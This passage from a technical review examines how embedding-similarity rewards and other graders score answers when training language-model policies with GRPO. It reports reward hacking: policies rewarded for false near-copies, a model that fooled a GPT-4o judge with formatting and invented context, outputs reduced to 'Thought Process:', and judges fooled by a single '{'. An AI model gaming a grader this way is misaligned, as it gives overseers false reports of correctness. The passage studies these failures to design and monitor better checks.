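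Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The training more than doubled the success rate in the first test, but the near-copy still scored higher about half the time. An indirect request is further from the original than a fair paraphrase would be, so the second row shows a harder test than most grading. The test data are also somewhat noisy, since people who checked a sample judged that 9 of 59 negations still conveyed the original intent.

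The encoder did much better when the researchers measured distances from the other request, passing 87.5% of the tests before training and 93.7% after. The negation is not a near-copy of that request, so it gains no advantage from similar wording. An embedding reward always measures from the reference, so it faces the harder version of the test whenever the policy writes a near-copy of the reference.

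When the researchers removed the generated hard positives and kept the hard negatives, the success rate on development data rose slightly, from 53.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy in classifying requests from ten examples fell from 87.8% to 83.0%, below the untrained encoder's 86.1%. The hard positives apparently kept the encoder from treating every difference in wording as a difference in meaning.

Truong and colleagues also varied the negations, using GPT-3.5 to negate each sentence in four ways: with "not", with words such as "no" or "never", with prefixes such as "un-", and by replacing the main verb with an opposite. Their encoder, HedgeMPNet, also starts from all-mpnet-base-v2. On NevIR, a search test with pairs of documents that differ in a negation, it ranked both documents correctly for both queries 40.6% of the time, compared with 18.1% for NegMPNet and 8.1% for the original encoder. Chance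 is 25%, but an encoder that ignores the negation can score lower because it ranks the same document first for both queries and always gets one wrong.

HedgeMPNet's training treats hedged sentences as matches, so "Copernicus will probably remove deleted content within 30 days" should move closer to the reference. That is sensible for separating doubt from denial, but when used as a reward, it could teach a policy to add "probably" to everything, since the hedge would lower the reward only slightly.

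### Negation combined with antonyms

An encoder that only detects "not" should fail on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark that combines negations with antonyms. For a sentence like "Copernicus will remove deleted content", the correct choice would resemble "Copernicus will not keep deleted content". The wrong choices would resemble "Copernicus will not remove deleted content" and "Copernicus will keep deleted content". With three candidates, chance accuracy is 33%.

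Cao tested eight general-purpose encoders (he calls them "universal"), two older ones, and three built on large language models. The last column shows a fix he also tested.

| Encoder | SemAntoNeg | After re-weighting with 200 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (older) | 31% | 45% |
| Average of the eight universal encoders | 59% | 74% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 55% | 72% |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 59% | 72% |
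| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 82% | 87% |

Newer encoders are clearly better, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct shows that ordinary embeddings can represent quite complicated negation. Size alone doesn't explain its lead, because SFR-Embedding-2_R is also built on a 7-billion-parameter model and scores no higher than the average universal encoder. Cao didn't isolate the cause, which could be the training data or the instructions supplied to these encoders with each text. He didn't test NegMPNet. A later version of CANNOT includes sentences from SemAntoNeg, so this wouldn't be a fair test of an encoder trained on that version.

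### Re-weighting the embedding

Cao's repair leaves the encoder unchanged and alters only the comparison. Let t, p and n be the unit-length embeddings of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation. The paraphrase's lead over the negation is a sum over the entries of the embedding:

cos(t, p) − cos(t, n) = Σₖ tₖ(pₖ − nₖ)

Each term shows how much entry k helps the paraphrase win. Cao averages this term over the training triplets and divides by the largest average, which gives a value v̄ₖ for each entry. The entry's weight is then

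wₖ = exp(α v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(α v̄ⱼ)

Before computing the cosine, the grader multiplies each entry of both embeddings by its weight. With α = 0, all weights are equal and the result is the ordinary cosine. With α = 2, the most helpful entry gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of an entry with v̄ₖ = 0. Because the weight applies to both embeddings, that entry's product counts about 55 times as much.

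With weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, the average universal encoder gained 14.5 points. Using 1,000 examples added only 1.4 more. The gain supports the view that the embeddings already contained much of the information, as the amplified negations in CLIP also suggested. The method needs only an encoder's output, so a customer could apply it to a commercial encoder without retraining the encoder. It can't do everything that retraining can, because it scales individual entries and so has difficulty amplifying a distinction spread thinly over hundreds of them.

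The gains were smaller on simple negations of STS-B sentences. The universal encoders scored the near-equivalent sentence above the negated copy 77.3% of the time before re-weighting and 81.9% after, so they still failed in about 18% of cases. Re-weighting also slightly lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings, from 86.6 to 85.7. Cao did not measure this effect for the SemAntoNeg weights, which brought the larger gain, because that benchmark has no similarity ratings.

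The STS-B weights also transferred poorly to SemAntoNeg, raising the average by only 2.4 points and barely changing the scores of two encoders. Anyone using this method should therefore learn the weights from the kind of errors the policy makes.

### Do numbers and names improve too?

Anschütz and colleagues tested NegMPNet on DEMETR, a collection of translations with deliberate errors. The figures show how strongly each kind of error lowers the encoder's score, so higher is better:

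| Error | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced name | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Replaced number | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Training on negation also made the encoder more sensitive to antonyms, which appear in some of the Wikipedia claims. It barely improved sensitivity to numbers, and sensitivity to names fell by two thirds. One likely reason is that a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation usually contain the same names and numbers. Since these don't help the encoder tell the paraphrase from the negation, training does little to increase its sensitivity to them.

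The obvious remedy is to train on hard negatives that contain other errors. *Domain Adaptation for Japanese Sentence Embeddings with Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes them by replacing noun phrases, which is close to swapping names. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) uses rules that insert "not", flip antonyms or swap in the definition of another word. It also generates its stress tests with these rules, so a good score shows only that the encoder learned the errors in its training data.

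Hoche and colleagues used a more general method that doesn't need rules for creating errors. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question several times, and a larger model marked the answers as right or wrong. Two right answers form a matching pair, and a wrong answer to the same question is the hard negative, so the negatives contain the model's own mistakes. The encoder also reads the question with each answer, which lets it focus on the relevant part. Removing the question lowered the score from 0.759 to 0.742.

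The improvement held across six other language models and six datasets not used in training. The choice of starting encoder barely mattered, as six different encoders ended up between 0.750 and 0.759. This is the most promising result for wrong facts in general, but it measures how well disagreement between answers predicts an error, not how often a wrong number or name still outscores a correct paraphrase.

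Encoders trained with wrong numbers as hard negatives are harder to find. In tests by Deng and colleagues, financial training, which exposes an encoder to many numbers, made almost no difference. That training didn't include such negatives, so the tests don't show whether they would help.

### What the training costs

NegMPNet became more sensitive to negation but lost some general ability. Its average score fell from 43.1 to 36.1 on search and from 80.3 to 77.6 on similarity ratings. HedgeMPNet lost about as much. On a smaller set of benchmarks, Truong and colleagues found that training on negations alone cut the search score from 48.5 to 30.9. Adding hedged sentences as matches raised it only to 34.6.

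Part of this loss follows from the training's purpose, which is to push contradictions apart. One of NegMPNet's largest drops, from 46.5 to 19.5, was on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument, and an encoder trained this way should do worse at that. Grading doesn't involve searching for documents, and a customer can keep a separate encoder for it.

A grader must also recognise correct answers that are worded differently, and the results on this are mixed. NegMPNet improved slightly on STS-B, from 83.4 to 84.2, but fell from 80.4 to 64.5 on BIOSSES, a set of rated biomedical sentence pairs, and from 90.2 to 77.7 on a test of duplicate technical questions. CANNOT consists mostly of general claims and reviews, so the encoder may have become less tolerant of rewording in specialised fields. A customer training a medical or technical policy would need to check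 this on their own references, because a grader that rejects correct paraphrases also pushes the policy towards copying.

These studies also don't test whether the repair works on long answers. The training texts are mostly single sentences, and about half of those Truong and colleagues started from have fewer than 15 words. If the effect of one "not" shrinks with length, as the earlier calculation suggests, a repair learned on short sentences may be too weak for a full page.

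### A policy that finds the remaining gaps

Better ranking of fixed pairs should help a policy, but correcting only one kind of error can push the policy harder towards another. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the Copernicus question, and retraining lowers the cosine of the negated near-copy from, say, 0.95 to 0.60 but leaves the other three unchanged.

| Answer | Cosine before | Advantage before | Cosine after | Advantage after |
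| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.85 | −0.28 | 0.85 | +0.52 |
| Near-copy with "not" | 0.95 | +0.96 | 0.60 | −1.47 |
| Near-copy with "90 days" | 0.94 | +0.84 | 0.94 | +1.23 |
| Vague answer | 0.75 | −1.52 | 0.75 | −0.28 |

The correct paraphrase now has a positive advantage, which is an improvement. But the answer with the wrong number now scores highest in the group, and its advantage has grown by nearly half. A policy that makes both negation and number errors would stop negating its answers but could keep giving wrong deadlines.

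The failures that remain after training with hard negatives matter more if they follow a pattern. Suppose an encoder ranks 95% of fixed test pairs correctly. The other 5% largely average out if they are scattered unpredictably, but if they mostly involve one wording or one type of fact, GRPO will reinforce that error wherever it appears, and an error that was rare in the test can become common in the answers.

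Retrained encoders still seem to miss some differences in meaning. NegMPNet handles "not" well, but its accuracy on search queries with exclusions ("apart from …") was 46.8%, compared with 69.3% for the encoder it came from and 50% for guessing. The closest evidence about selecting outputs with a retrained model is Amrhein and Sennrich's retrained COMET, which still selected some translations with wrong numbers and names. It could only select from a fixed set of candidates, while a policy in training can also learn to produce more of the errors that the reward misses.

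A developer could respond by collecting the policy's own high-scoring false answers, adding them as hard negatives and retraining the encoder before continuing. Hoche and colleagues' method could supply these negatives, since it already samples a model's answers and has another model mark them. If a few thousand marked answers were enough to improve 40,000 grades, this would take far fewer calls to the marking model than using it as the reward. But each round changes the reward, so the developer would have to recompute the stored reference embeddings and could no longer compare average rewards between rounds. Any false answer that the marking model misses would also enter the training data as correct, and the encoder would learn to place it close to true answers.

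## Checks that catch what cosine similarity misses

A developer can find many weak points in an embedding reward before training. For each of several dozen reference answers, the developer writes five texts: a correct paraphrase, a negated copy, a copy with a changed number, a copy with a swapped name, and an off-topic answer. The grader scores all five against the reference, and the developer counts how often the paraphrase beats each kind of wrong answer. OpenAI similarly recommends testing language model graders on answers whose order of quality is already known, to confirm that the scores follow that order.

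The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern that researchers have measured.

| Reference answer about | Paraphrase | Negated | Changed number | Swapped name | Off-topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion deadline | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Refund period | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Breach notice | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Support hours | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
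| **Paraphrase wins** | – | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The usual summary figures would hide this failure. The paraphrases average 0.91 and the off-topic answers 0.35, which looks like a clear separation. If people grade the paraphrases 1 and the off-topic answers 0, the correlation between grade and cosine is 0.99. One false answer, which gives the wrong number for the deletion deadline, scores higher than all four paraphrases. Adding it lowers the correlation only to 0.76, because the few easy off-topic cases keep the correlation high.

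In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) sorted 8,827 answers into eight classes, from exact to contradictory, and checked how often a metric scored the better of two answers higher. BERTScore did so 56% of the time overall. But when both answers contained the right answer and one added true information while the other added something false, it scored the one with true additions higher only 31% of the time. The overall figure was above chance because of easy pairs, such as an equivalent answer against an invalid one.

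The paraphrases in the test should be about as loosely worded as the policy's own answers, so correct answers sampled from the untrained policy are ideal. With 100 references, an encoder with a true success rate of 80% would usually score between 72% and 88%, so small differences between encoders could easily be due to chance.

If the test fails, the developer can try an improved encoder or add a check that reads the texts in a different way.

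### Comparing numbers and names

The simplest check is a program that extracts the numbers and names from both texts, converts them to a standard form and compares them. It can treat "thirty days" and "720 hours" as "30 days" if someone has written rules for number words and units. It rejects the near-copy with 90 days however long the answer is, because it compares only the numbers and names. But it accepts the negated near-copy, which has the right number and name, and it can't determine which of two companies bought the other.

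Most measurements of such programs come from maths, where they compare final answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On a set of general science questions, one program accepted only 47% of the correct answers. The programs also rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

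A checker's settings strongly affect which answers it accepts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an audit of four configurations of common maths checkers, which accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because its tolerance grew with the number. That tolerance might be acceptable for a population figure, but not for an account number.

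### Models that read both texts together

An NLI model can catch the negation that a comparison of numbers and names misses. Unlike an encoder, it takes both texts as one input, so its attention layers can directly compare "will remove" in one text with "will not remove" in the other. It then gives a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral.

The order of the texts matters. If the reference entails the answer, the answer adds nothing unsupported. If the answer entails the reference, it leaves nothing out. Yotkova and colleagues combine the two directions in a score called CAP. A small model first turns the question and each answer into a statement, since "30 days" alone claims nothing. Each direction then earns its probability of entailment plus 0.3 times its probability of neutrality, and the total is

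CAP = 0.85 × (reference → answer) + 0.15 × (answer → reference)

If the NLI model assigns probability 1 to the right labels, a full paraphrase scores 1 and the negated near-copy scores 0. On the same eight classes, CAP scored the better answer higher 78% of the time.

A policy trained with CAP as its reward would probably learn to say less, though, because CAP favors incomplete answers over answers with valid additions. The reference entails the vague answer "Copernicus removes deleted content fairly soon", at least if 30 days counts as soon, but the vague answer doesn't entail the reference. It therefore gets 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90. An answer that gives the deadline and adds a true detail missing from the reference gets 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.41. Weighting the two directions equally would give both answers 0.65. In the measurements, answers with valid additions outscored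 incomplete ones only 16% of the time.

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used only the second direction, asking whether the answer entails the reference. This penalises vagueness, but a right answer with an invented claim attached can still pass. They tested the method on 3,000 answers that people had marked right or wrong:

| Grader | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 48.8% |
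| NLI | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% |
| NLI plus a check for the reference's exact words | 84.5% |

Their abstract gives 89.9%, which doesn't match these results. The figures are also less impressive than they look, because the published scores imply that about 73% of the answers were right, so a grader that accepted everything would be 73% accurate. The scores also imply that the NLI model accepted about 10% of the wrong answers and GPT-4o about 13%, while both rejected 18% to 19% of the right ones.

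NLI models can also be misled by shared words, which is worrying when the wrong answers are near-copies. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), the unfinished sentence "Bar is at" got a high entailment score because its words appeared in the source text. Another model output treated a man's expectation of cold weather as if the weather had arrived. An answer that Copernicus "plans to" delete the content might pass for the same reason.

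Long answers need a check on each sentence. In *Self-Correcting RAG*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) score each sentence of an answer against retrieved evidence with an NLI model and average the scores, with a severe penalty for contradictions. They use the result to search for a good answer, not to train a policy. Without the penalty, one false sentence among ten would lower the score by only a tenth. Their formula takes each sentence's highest score across the pieces of evidence, so a sentence that contradicts one piece can escape much of the penalty if another piece is merely irrelevant. A grader could avoid this by comparing each sentence with the whole reference.

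A model of the same kind can learn to judge correctness directly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter model to read the question, answer and reference together and decide whether the answer is right. Its accuracy on 15 benchmarks ranged from 88% to 99.7%, compared with 67% to 94% for rules that extract and match the final answer. A larger language model produced the labels, which matched human judgments on 97.5% of a sample. The small model takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, so the 40,000 grades in the earlier example would take a little over two hours.

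Li and colleagues used PrefBERT as a GRPO reward. It has a similar design but was trained on quality ratings, so its good results are only weak evidence that it catches factual errors.

### Language model judges

A language model judge can read the same three texts and also follow instructions, such as to accept extra detail but fail any answer with the wrong deadline. Recent judges usually agree with people when given a reference. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a Qwen3-32B judge matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol matched human labels on 90% to 93% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a DeepSeek judge agreed with a human reviewer on 120 of 124 answers.

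Much of a judge model's accuracy comes from having a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even small Qwen3 models came close to human agreement when given one, while judges without a reference did worse.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared several graders on the same answers to trivia questions. Annotators looked up the facts themselves, so the results separate the two kinds of mistake.

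| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match with a reference | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Reference appears in the answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a small trained model | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Language model judge, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm, their own judge, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise looks for evidence on Wikipedia. It recovers many right answers missing from the references, but gives more credit to wrong ones than the plain judge does. For a question with only one right answer, like the Copernicus deadline, the plain judge's strictness should do less harm.

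The closest test to swapped names comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave judges a reference, an answer that matched it and an answer that named something else. GPT-5's grades were 97.6% to 100% correct, depending on the questions. They then replaced the reference with a false one and asked the judges to follow it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, because it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A company whose rules differ from common practice, or have changed recently, should test its judge on those rules.

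Model graders don't always agree closely with people. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded answers from a policy assistant for students on a scale from 0 to 2, using the documents the assistant had retrieved. Its average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people. Agreement on individual answers was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

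### Multiply, don't average

A check helps little if the grader combines it badly with the similarity score. Suppose the check gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, and a false near-copy of the reference answer has a cosine similarity of 0.94.

- Equal average: (0 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.47
- Gate: 0 × 0.94 = 0

With a gate, an answer earns no reward for similarity unless it passes the check. OpenAI's example of a combined grader averages the scores for a name and an email address, so a record with the wrong address can still earn up to 0.5. The same formulas allow multiplication and minimums, so a customer could write a gate instead.

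The average may look harmless, since with equal weights every right answer still scores at least as high as every wrong one. The trouble comes from how GRPO treats the wrong answers. Consider a group of eight in which only the paraphrase passes the check:

| Answers | Cosine | Advantage with the average | Advantage with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct paraphrase | 0.86 | +2.59 | +2.65 |
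| One false near-copy | 0.94 | +0.17 | −0.38 |
| Six vague answers | 0.70 | −0.46 | −0.38 |

With the average, training slightly reinforces the false answer. If a seventh vague answer replaced the paraphrase, the near-copy's advantage would rise to +2.65. With the gate, all eight answers would then score 0, so there would be no update.

Researchers have used gates for other rewards too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose summed reward gave credit for good sourcing and low cost even when the answer was wrong. Making that credit depend on correctness fixed the problem. *ETR* (2026) gives −1 for a wrong answer and 1 plus a graded bonus for a right one. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a summed reward can also fail on correct answers, because the other components can give them a negative advantage.

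A gate removes the partial credit that made similarity attractive. If a policy is right 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no right answer (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and it learns nothing from those groups. Ordinary fine-tuning beforehand reduces this problem. *CoRPO* (2025) keeps graded rewards but is designed to prevent any answer below a correctness threshold from receiving a positive advantage.

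Errors in a check also become errors in the gate that uses it. Huang and colleagues accept an answer if it passes the rules and consult a model only if it fails. This works in maths because a matching final answer is almost certainly right. In prose, a correct number is much weaker evidence that the whole answer is right, so the grader should require an answer to pass both the number check and either the NLI check or the judge. This rejects more correct answers. If two checks each independently reject 10% of them, together they reject 19%.

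If the gate is reliable, the similarity score may be unnecessary, because among answers that pass, it mostly rewards sounding like the reference.

### When the policy learns to fool the judge

A judge that agrees with people on fixed answers can still fail in training. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA, using GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference. GPT-4o also graded the model's answers on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from about 5% to about 95% after about 400 updates.

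The model had hardly learned any new facts. At the end of training, after the score had fallen from its peak, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the SimpleQA answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words, down from 8.0% before training. Grading the same answers five times gave almost the same result, so random variation in GPT-4o's grading doesn't explain the gap.

The answers had acquired headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections labelled "Key context". To test whether the formatting mattered, Su had GPT-4o and then another OpenAI model reformat answers from other models without changing their content. GPT-4o then accepted 7 to 17 percentage points more of them. Formatting clearly biased the judge, but a gain of 17 points can't account for a rise of 90. The invented context may have made the false answers more convincing, or the policy may have learned a style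 that the reformatting didn't reproduce.

Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one under which the grader judges only whether the two answers are equivalent and can reply in one word. The problem hasn't returned in many later runs, which is encouraging, but it had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, and the new prompt wasn't tested on its own against the policy that had exploited the old one.

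Much cruder tricks can also fool a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and eventually 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Huang and colleagues found that a single "{" or a string of gibberish could fool many judges that write out their reasoning. Models that return only a verdict were much harder to fool, and one of them showed no sign of reward hacking when used in training. This is a good reason to prefer a small trained classifier to a judge that writes out its reasoning, if the classifier is accurate enough on the task.

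### Watching for a split during training

Su's separate test set gave no protection because the same judge scored it. A useful monitor needs a different measure as well as different questions.

Huang and colleagues used a smaller fine-tuned model to supply the training reward and GPT-4o as a separate check. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, generated answers and had GPT-4o grade them. The two scores rose together until about update 450. Then the reward surged, and later GPT-4o's score dropped steeply. The fine-tuned grader had looked like an improvement beforehand because its precision on fixed answers had risen from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

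Developers using an embedding reward should monitor the share of answers with the right numbers and names, and the share that an NLI model marks as contradicting the reference. Once a check is part of the reward, however, the policy may learn to satisfy the check without giving correct answers, so developers should keep at least one check out of the reward. A second language model judge is less independent than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. People should therefore check some of the highest-scoring answers against the facts.

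Small samples can create a false alarm. If about half the answers are right, accuracy measured on 150 answers is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and on 1,000 answers by about 3. Using the same questions at every checkpoint removes some of this noise. A sensible rule is to stop training when the reward has risen and the independent measure has fallen at two checkpoints in a row. The developer should then return to the last checkpoint before the two measures diverged, even if a later one has a higher reward, and include the high-scoring false answers in the test for the next grader.
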